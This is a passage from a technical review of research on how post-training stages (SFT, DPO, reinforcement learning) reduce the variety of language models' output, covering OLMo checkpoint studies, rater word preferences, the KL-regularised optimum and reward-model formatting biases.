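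Some of the lost variety may also come from a change in content. GPT-4o wrote very few quotations, which are common in news and bring in fragments, questions and words like "I" and "you". Personal pronouns were among the word types that most distinguished the older models from the newer ones. A model that has only a headline must invent any quotation it includes, so part of the base models' more human variety may have come from invented quotations. Gude and colleagues suggest that post-training against false statements made GPT-4o avoid quotations.

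### Repeating the other speaker's grammar

In conversation, people tend to reuse each other's sentence structures without noticing. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, tested whether models do the same, using eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model replaced one speaker in 707 written English dialogues, from the sixth turn onwards.

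A program broke every turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Eberstadt then checked which rules from the human's last turn reappeared in the reply. On average, base models reused about 16% of these rules and chat models about 22%. The chat model had the higher rate in all eight pairs, and every chat model's replies overlapped more with the previous turn than the original human replies did.

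However, a reply with more grammatical structure will share more rules with any sentence. Suppose the previous turn has ten rules. A short reply with five rules might repeat two of them, and a longer reply with fifteen might repeat four. The overlap doubles from 20% to 40% of the previous turn's rules, even though repeated rules make up a smaller share of the longer reply.

Eberstadt used two comparisons to separate this effect from a stronger tendency to copy. In the first, the program compared each reply with a turn from an unrelated conversation. Chat models overlapped more than base models even with the unrelated turn, and switching to the real previous turn raised their overlap by less than it raised the base models'. In the second, a statistical model compared replies with the same number of distinct rules. After this adjustment, the odds that a chat model would reuse a given rule were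 about 40% lower than for its base model, compared with 56% higher without it.

The grammar of chat models' replies is therefore closer to that of the previous turn mainly because the replies contain more structure. The adjusted figure is descriptive, since post-training changes how much structure a reply contains. Shared topics may also account for some of the overlap with the real previous turn. The dialogues came from websites for learners of English, and the models could write at most 40 tokens per reply, so the result may not hold for longer conversations.

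## At which stage of post-training do style and variety change?

In early studies, some researchers attributed the loss of variety to RLHF and others to DPO or SFT. Newer studies that compare OLMo checkpoints stage by stage explain part of this disagreement. SFT and DPO can both reduce variety, and the size of each reduction depends on the training data, the task, and whether researchers measure variety in meaning or in style. The final stage, reinforcement learning, usually changes little.

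### Conflicting early answers

Researchers often call a loss of variety "mode collapse", because the model keeps returning to a few of the many answers it could give. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analyzed 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became worse at writing from different authors' perspectives. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* describes a similar loss of variety in book reviews and code, and reports that simple changes to prompts and sampling didn't fix it. Both papers attribute the problem to alignment in general.

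Other studies linked the loss of variety to a particular stage. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF reduced variety compared with SFT. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured each step of a typical pipeline, and Karouzos and colleagues cite it as evidence that the reward step reduces variety in creative tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attributed a similar loss in reasoning tasks to SFT.

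These findings can all be correct, because the researchers studied different models and tasks. A comparison that starts from an SFT model also can't detect what SFT has already removed. And if a model goes through each stage only once, researchers can't tell whether a loss comes from the training method or from the data the developers used with it.

### Three lines of training from one base model

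Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 OLMo 3 models that have 7 billion parameters and share a base model. The Think models reason step by step before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, short stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

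| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of variety happened during SFT. The Instruct line lost variety more gradually, although SFT still removed more than DPO. Both lines ended at about the same level of variety.

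These averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, SFT removed more variety than DPO on nine tasks, and DPO removed more on the other six. For one set of news summaries, SFT removed 20% and DPO 53%. For short stories, SFT removed 49% and DPO 9%, close to the 56% and 6% in the Think line. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO restored 21% and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. A study of only one of these tasks could have attributed the loss mainly to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, depending on the task.

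The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning can leave variety almost intact, but most of these models also changed little in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. One version that trained for longer on code is a better test, because the share of a set of programming problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 2% to 67%. Its semantic diversity on those problems didn't fall.

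### Why the researchers point to the data

The Think and Instruct lines used the same methods in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between them mainly to the training data. The answers in Think's SFT examples came mostly from two models. If both models nearly always suggest the same five names for a café, a model that imitates them well will too. Instruct's 2.2 million examples drew on more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

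However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had 38% of the base model's semantic diversity, and training on the Instruct examples raised this to 62%. The 38% loss in the table therefore combines a 62-point fall and a 24-point rise. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.12 after Think's SFT, then rose to 0.33 after Instruct's.

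The second round of SFT made the model's answers more varied, which is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow them. But because the Instruct data came second, its own effect is harder to judge. A base model trained only on those examples might have kept more than 62% of its variety, or less. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may partly be a general effect of retraining a collapsed model. The two datasets also differ in subject matter and in whether the examples include reasoning. To show that the number of teachers matters, researchers would have to train the same base model on datasets that differ only in that respect.

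Karouzos and colleagues similarly attribute DPO's small effect in the Think line to SFT having left little variety to remove. But DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining variety in the Think line, 11% compared with about 37% in the Instruct line. They suggest that DPO has less effect on a model with little variety because the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would already write. The preference data may also have contributed, since only the Instruct line's data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

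Another possibility is that reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers less varied. To test this, the researchers made the models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. They report that variety didn't recover, and their scores support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the finished model's average variety score stayed at 0.118. But on the three summarisation tasks, the average rose from 0.11 to 0.24, and for summaries of Reddit posts it came close to the base model's level. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may come from the drop in quality.

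### Different words, similar stories

In the Think line's short stories, lexical diversity rose while semantic diversity fell. The table shows both at each stage. The last column is the Vendi score, which estimates how many different stories there are among the 16.

| Stage | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Different stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 |
| After SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
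| After DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 |

Both changes happened mostly at SFT, and they can occur together. For example, 16 stories might all be about grown-up siblings who clear out their mother's house and find a box of letters. If each story has its own names, images and sentences, few word sequences recur and lexical diversity is high. But the stories are about the same thing, so their embeddings are close together and semantic diversity is low. A base model might instead write a heist, a war diary and a fairy tale, which keeps semantic diversity high, but repeat whole sentences within each one, which lowers lexical diversity.

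The study's low temperature explains only part of the lexical rise. At its recommended settings, the base model had a lexical score of 0.36 for stories, still less than half the finished model's, and a semantic score of 0.59.

Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether sentences in different answers contradict each other. A score of 1 means that the sentences neither agree nor conflict, and higher scores mean more contradiction. For stories, the base model scored 1.16, the finished Think model 1.12 and the finished Instruct model 1.02. The tuned models' stories therefore still differ in their events, even if they are similar in subject and approach.

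### Fewer errors, and fewer kinds of correct answer

Some variety is not worth keeping because it comes from mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem in eight of 16 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the others. Training that removes the mistakes will make its answers more alike, even if the correct answers don't change.

To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all answers and across correct answers only. A fall among the correct answers can't come from removing errors. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers, calculated from the published scores.

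| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
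| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

By this calculation, real narrowing accounts for more than half of the loss in five of the six tasks. The paper's summary gives broadly similar shares for most tasks but only 38% for MBPP, which is hard to reconcile with its published scores. The HumanEval figure is unreliable because the base model solved fewer than 2% of the problems on the first attempt, so its score for correct answers is based on very few problems.

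Variety can be useful even in mathematics. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It left the finished Think model's accuracy at 93%, because that model's 16 answers were nearly identical. For 95% of the problems, at least one of the base model's 16 answers was correct, about the same share as for the tuned models. Post-training therefore made the model much more reliable on these problems without greatly increasing the number it could solve.

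Stories have no correct answer, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini choose between a tuned model's story and the base model's. It chose the Instruct line's stories 93% of the time after SFT, 97% after DPO and 97% after reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models kept about as much variety as the base model on this task, but their stories were chosen only about half the time. Most of the Instruct line's measured improvement therefore happened during SFT, as did most of its loss of variety.

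These win rates don't show that better stories have to be more alike. The judge compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for writing the same kind of story 16 times. The base model was also easy to beat because it was sampled at a temperature that made it repeat itself, and a chat model acting as judge may rate prose like its own more highly. Once a model wins 93% of its comparisons, its win rate can't rise much further even if its stories improve.

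### Story continuations at four stages

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much stories differ in meaning. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured style, emotion and movement between topics. They used 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 that recruited writers wrote from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had OLMo 32B checkpoints from each stage write five continuations from each point.

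The style measures use an embedding model trained to represent how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. Style distance is the maximum mean discrepancy between the embeddings of model sentences and those of human sentences. Style variance measures how much continuations differ from one another in average style, relative to the human endings. A classifier also assigned an emotion to each sentence. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

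| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style distance from human text | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Style variance | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
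| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |

The two style measures overlap because this version of the discrepancy also rises when variety falls. The increase in distance may therefore partly reflect the loss of variety shown in the row below it.

Li and colleagues measured how unevenly a text changes topic by calculating the distance in meaning between each sentence and the one before it, then dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A human writer might stay with a conversation in a kitchen for six sentences and then jump to a funeral a year later, which produces several small distances and one large one. The finished model's average distance was slightly larger than the human average, 1.17 against 1.13, but its distances were more equal in size.

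Most of the fall in conflict came at SFT, while most of the fall in surprise and curiosity came at DPO. Fear and anxiety, however, rose from 8% of human sentences to 10% of the finished model's, and sadness and loss rose from 9% to 11%. The "flattening" is therefore better described as a loss of anger, disagreement and curiosity than as a loss of all emotion. In a test, the classifier missed nearly half of the conflict and surprise sentences, but Li and colleagues argue that such errors would make the gap between human and model text look smaller than it is.

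The base model's figures should be treated with more caution. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. Li and colleagues ran every model at a high temperature (1.2), so some of the base model's output may have been barely coherent. They attribute its high rate of conflict to emotional writing on the web, but incoherent text could also have caused classifier errors and inflated the style variance.

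### A change of prompt between base and SFT

The base model received only the opening of the story. The later checkpoints also received an instruction, inside a chat template, to continue the story in the same style and voice. The base and SFT models therefore differ in both training and prompt.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by giving the base model the instruction as plain text. The table shows style variance relative to human text. It was recalculated on matched stories, so the *New Yorker* figures differ from those above.

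| Stories | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Workshop stories | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone accounts for about 93% of the drop in variance between base and SFT. When both models have the instruction, SFT and DPO each lower the variance by 0.18. SFT had the larger effect in the workshop stories. In the StoryStar stories, SFT raised the variance and DPO then cut it by more than three quarters. The StoryStar result comes from only 100 stories, but it is another case of SFT making a model's output more varied.

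The other results depend less on the prompt. When the base model was given the instruction, the share of its *New Yorker* sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 79% to 69%, still far above the 37% after SFT. Its topic changes became slightly more uneven, whereas SFT made them more even. The losses of emotion and unevenness at SFT therefore come mostly from training, although the control didn't include the chat template.

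### Convergence on one style

Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41% of the human-written endings from the *New Yorker*, 27% of those from the workshop and 23% of those from StoryStar, a spread of about 18 percentage points. In the checkpoints' continuations of the same stories, the spread was about 12 points after SFT, 4 after DPO and 3 after reinforcement learning. The largest style distance between any two human collections was 0.61, compared with 0.01 between any two sets of the finished model's continuations. The finished model wrote in almost the same style for every source, even though it was instructed to match the author's voice.

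That style is closer to the amateur stories than to *The New Yorker*. For the workshop stories, style distance from the human text fell at every stage, from 0.09 in the base model to 0.02 after the last stage, while for StoryStar it stayed at about 0.02 throughout. A researcher who tested only amateur fiction would have concluded that post-training brings style closer to human writing or leaves the distance unchanged.

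Li and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In all nine combinations of model and story collection, the chat model wrote fewer sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity. Style variance fell sharply in Gemma, but in Llama it rose for both amateur collections. The narrowing of style may therefore depend more on the developer's training recipe than the loss of emotion does.

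### Flattening or good editing?

Li and colleagues raise the objection that post-training might simply edit a base model that overwrites, since an editor also cuts excess emotion, smooths out erratic jumps and makes a writer's style more consistent. They argue in reply that the tuned models overcorrect, falling further below human levels of emotion than the base model was above them. They also point out that the models' continuations differ most from the fiction in *The New Yorker*, which is professionally edited.

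The published figures show that the models overshoot the human level. The share of conflict sentences went from 27 points above the human level in the base model to 12 points below it in the finished model. For surprise and curiosity, the gap went from 12 points above to 8 below. The finished model was closer to human writing on both measures. Only its share of neutral sentences ended slightly further from the human level, going from 15.5 points below to 16.4 above.

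The comparison with *The New Yorker* is more convincing. With the same prompt, style distance from its stories rose from 0.41 after SFT to 0.53 after DPO, so DPO moved the model away from the magazine's edited prose. Still, one magazine doesn't represent all professional fiction. Li and colleagues also didn't ask readers to rate the continuations and make no claim about their quality, so the results don't show that readers would enjoy the stories less.

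### A test based on surprise

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the four stages of OLMo 2 7B with their surprise-based score, which is high when answers are plausible but hard to predict from one another. Each checkpoint generated ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. For 150 general prompts, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. For 39 prompts chosen to allow many different answers, the average scores were 0.481, 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303, in the same order.

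SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall on the general prompts and just under two thirds on the others. Here too, the base model got plain text prompts while the later checkpoints got a chat template, so the SFT step includes a change in prompt format. The researchers also limited answers to 100 tokens and cut them to equal lengths, so the test mostly compared how answers begin. Lin and colleagues found that chat models differ most from their base models near the start of an answer, so this test may overstate the loss across a full answer.

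### Where the three studies agree

The next table puts the main results on a common scale by giving the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score. The last row shows how much style varied among the five continuations of the same opening, the result in Li and colleagues' study most similar to the other measures.

| Study | What varies | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
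| Karouzos and colleagues, Think | Meaning | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct | Meaning | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, general prompts | Predictability from other answers | −32 | −9 | −1 |
| Li and colleagues, *The New Yorker* | Style | −17 | −46 | +6 |

All three studies found that the finished models produced less varied text than their base models. The studies sampled at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, so an unusual temperature setting is unlikely to explain the shared result. In all three, reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO changed variety by only a few points on average, although its effect can be much larger on a particular task, as it was on GSM8K.

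The studies disagree about the relative effects of SFT and DPO, perhaps partly because SFT has more effect on the kind of story a model tells and DPO has more effect on the style. In both of Karouzos and colleagues' supervised lines, stories became more alike in meaning mainly at SFT. In Li and colleagues' study, continuations of the same story became more alike in style mainly at DPO.

The evidence for this is indirect. Li and colleagues used larger models, and their prompts contained at least 40% of a story, which fixed much of the plot and left less variety for SFT to reduce. Measuring both meaning and style in the same set of stories would be a better test. All the stage-by-stage results come from OLMo models, whose developers share data and methods between generations, so other developers' models may lose variety at different stages.

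### What this leaves open about individual words

These three studies measure variety and broad features of style, but none tracks how often particular words appear at each stage. Typical wording and variety can change separately, so the stage at which variety falls may not be the stage at which models begin to overuse certain words. Researchers could find out by having all four OLMo checkpoints continue the same abstracts from the same prompt and counting those words in each checkpoint's output.

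Some evidence suggests that particular words in language models' stories come from preference data, even though most of the semantic narrowing in OLMo 3's stories happened at SFT. Li and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), which traces the names, settings and professions that recur in these stories to preference data, not to the pretraining corpus.

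## Why do slight preferences and few examples have large effects?

Preference tuning can turn a slight preference into a large change because it multiplies the odds of a favoured answer by an exponential function of the reward. Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like or learn preferences that raters don't have, and a model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's habits. The mathematics is clear, but the evidence that raters prefer the words chat models overuse is weak, and nobody has fully explained why so many of the models' stories feature a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

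### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether people prefer abstracts with more of the words that Llama's chat model uses more often than its base model. They used GPT-4o to reduce 50 medical abstracts to keywords, then had the chat model write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept the new abstracts of 90 to 110 words and scored each by adding up points for its words. A word's points were the percentage increase in its frequency from the base model to the chat model, divided by 1,000, so "nuanced" added 8.3 points and "of" almost nothing. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then used the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

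Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person chose between the two versions in 20 pairs and answered five further items that checked their attention and English. They excluded 187 people (46.8%), most of them for failing the attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

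The exclusion rate is high, although the paper cites other online studies with similar rates. Excluding so many people may also have made the test less realistic. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters might treat certain words as a sign of quality, and the checks removed many of the hurried participants.

The result also suggests a slight preference without establishing one. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each pair received about 135 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the p-value they report for it tests whether the share differs from zero, not from 50%, which is the relevant comparison. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 49% to 55.5% and a p-value of about 0.13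 for a difference from 50%.

Some words may put readers off. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data and suspect the word stood out to readers.

They had seen something similar in their 2024 study, where 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without typical AI words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% preferred the version without the AI words, but the other pairs showed no clear preference. However, GPT-3.5 had been told to work the words in, which may have made those abstracts worse. For the 2025 experiment, they discarded every abstract containing any of the 21 words on their earlier list, so its result doesn't apply directly to "delve" or "underscore".

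### The theory about African English

Willison's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* summarises a theory the journalist Alex Hern put forward in 2024. AI companies hire many raters in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. Those raters may have taught the models to favour words like "delve".

The evidence for this theory is circumstantial. Willison calls it "pretty solid" but doesn't test it. Juzek and Ward's small search of English from different countries found no support for it. Their 2025 experiment can't settle the question, because it included no raters from Britain or the United States for comparison and no abstracts containing "delve".

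Another possible explanation is that the models picked up the preferences of a generation, since raters tend to be young and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. The rating task may also encourage people to judge unfamiliar text by its vocabulary. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same pairs to people of different ages in Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States, with and without time pressure. That experiment would not test whether contractors who write example answers for SFT pass on their own vocabulary, which can happen without anyone preferring it.

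### How training multiplies a preference

For a single prompt, let π(y) and π_ref(y) be the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give answer y, and r(y) its reward. The objective of preference tuning, reward minus the KL penalty, is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The best possible π turns out to be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

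β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). When comparing two answers, Z cancels as well:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

In the standard reward model, a preference of 52.4% to 47.6%, or odds of about 1.1 to 1, corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Dividing this gap by β raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the tenth power is about 2.6, so two versions that were equally likely would end up at 72% and 28%. At β = 0.05, the twentieth power is about 6.8, and the split becomes 87% to 13%.

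However, this gap is between whole abstracts that differ in many words. If ten words contributed equally, each would account for about 0.0096 of it, and each word's odds would rise by only about 10% at β = 0.1. For a single word to become 29 times as common, as "underscore" did in Llama, raters would have to prefer text containing it about 58% of the time. Either raters like some words much more than the experiment suggests, or preference tuning isn't the only cause of the increase.

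At β = 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds of the more popular version by about 15,000, and the less popular version would practically disappear. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps and the reward model first has to detect a small preference among noisy ratings. The formula shows which way training pushes and why the push can be strong, but it can't predict how often a finished model will use a word.

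### When raters prefer familiar text

A liking for certain words doesn't explain why a model keeps telling the same joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this partly to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after seeing them often. The paper represents the bias by adding a term to the reward:

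r(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y) + noise

The larger α is, the more raters favour text that the reference model considers probable. With this reward, leaving out the noise, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises the probabilities they had before training to a power above one and rescales them, as a lower temperature would.

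Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two people hear the same joke rises from 38% to 50%, although raters never judged one joke to be better than another.

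To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another.

At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7, and the most common joke would make up about 97% of the answers. But the researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Correcting for this lowers the power to about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and about 1.03 for a 200-token answer. A power of 1.03 is roughly like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.97. The estimate of α may also include some real differences in quality, because two equally correct answers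 can differ in clarity, and clear text may be more probable.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove raters' bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that perfectly reproduces raters' preferences also reproduces this bias.

Typicality bias can help explain a loss of variety, but not why a rare word becomes common. If the reference model writes "delve" 1% of the time and "examine" 99% of the time, squaring the probabilities reduces "delve" to about 0.01%. The word spreads only if raters or the reward model favour it directly, or if the reference model already uses it often.

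### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, using five short prompts such as "Write a story." The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, with little difference between the models.

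The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse. About half of the stories contained "lighthouse", and about a quarter contained "Elias". More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno compared the frequencies of these words with those in 2,700 contemporary novels and in OLMo 3's training data, where they used a classifier to find the fiction. The figures are occurrences per million words.

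| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The name "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in novels. It is also 46 times as common in their stories as in post-training fiction, where the name is more common than in novels. "Lighthouse" is about 300 times as common in the models' stories as in post-training fiction.

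The words are concentrated in the later stages of OLMo 3's post-training data.

| Stage | Stories | With one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

These counts add up to 3,010, but the paper's text gives 3,053. With either total, fewer than 4% of the post-training stories contain any of the words. A model that only imitated this collection would use them in about one story in 26.

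That comparison may still be slightly unfair, because the prompts differ. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, written in answer to detailed requests. A model asked only to "write a story" might draw mainly on the few training examples with equally open prompts. If there were 100 such examples and 60 featured lighthouses, lighthouses would be rare in the whole collection but common in the examples the model drew on. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect, but they don't give figures by type of prompt.

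The DPO count is also incomplete because it covers only the chosen answers. Training would favour the words strongly if they appeared in 8% of the chosen answers and 2% of the rejected ones, but only slightly, if at all, if they appeared in 8% of both. The reinforcement-learning count is even harder to interpret, because at that stage a model learns from scores on its own answers rather than by imitating stored ones.

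The odds formula shows how preference tuning could close the gap. Suppose that, after SFT, a model used one of the words in 3% of its stories. Raising that share to 88% would require multiplying the odds by about 240. At β = 0.1, that would take a reward gap of 0.55, so raters would have to prefer such stories about 63% of the time, though nobody has measured whether they do.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models towards the safest stories they have seen. Many of the post-training stories contain crude humour, adult content or copyrighted characters, while a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper is inoffensive. Hamilton and Mimno leave testing this explanation to future work. Researchers could repeat the preference tuning without the unsafe stories and measure how often the model writes about lighthouses.

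*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) later described the finding more confidently, as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno found stories that contain the pattern, but they didn't train a model without those stories or compare OLMo's output between training stages. They also couldn't search the training data of the other three models.

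### Preferences that raters don't have

Reward models can develop a strong bias from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 pairs of answers and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without the list. The table shows how often the resulting reward model scored the version with a list higher.

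| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to produce most of the effect. In an ordinary pair, the two answers differ in many ways, so no single feature fully explains the choice. The added pairs differed only in format, and all of them favored the same one. The remaining data contained no lists that could have taught the reward model a different preference, so the same number of pairs might have less influence in an unfiltered dataset.

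The researchers then used biased reward models to train versions of Llama 3 8B, with β at 0.1 for DPO and starting at 0.01 for reinforcement learning. Bold text and lists became more common. The increase was larger when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to rank. After 20,000 prompts, this training had added about as much formatting as ordinary DPO had after 60,000. Adding a list can raise a model's score even if the content of the answer doesn't improve.

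People like some of these features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether people like the features themselves by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or length. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on the full dataset. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The reward models mostly agreed with people about lists but disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

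The reward models may have learned to favor technical terms because they coincide with accuracy. If experts' answers contain more of these terms and raters choose those answers for their accuracy, a reward model trained only on the choices may partly reward the terms themselves. The rewritten answers were rather extreme, though. In one, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". People who dislike that may not mind the milder jargon in ordinary answers.

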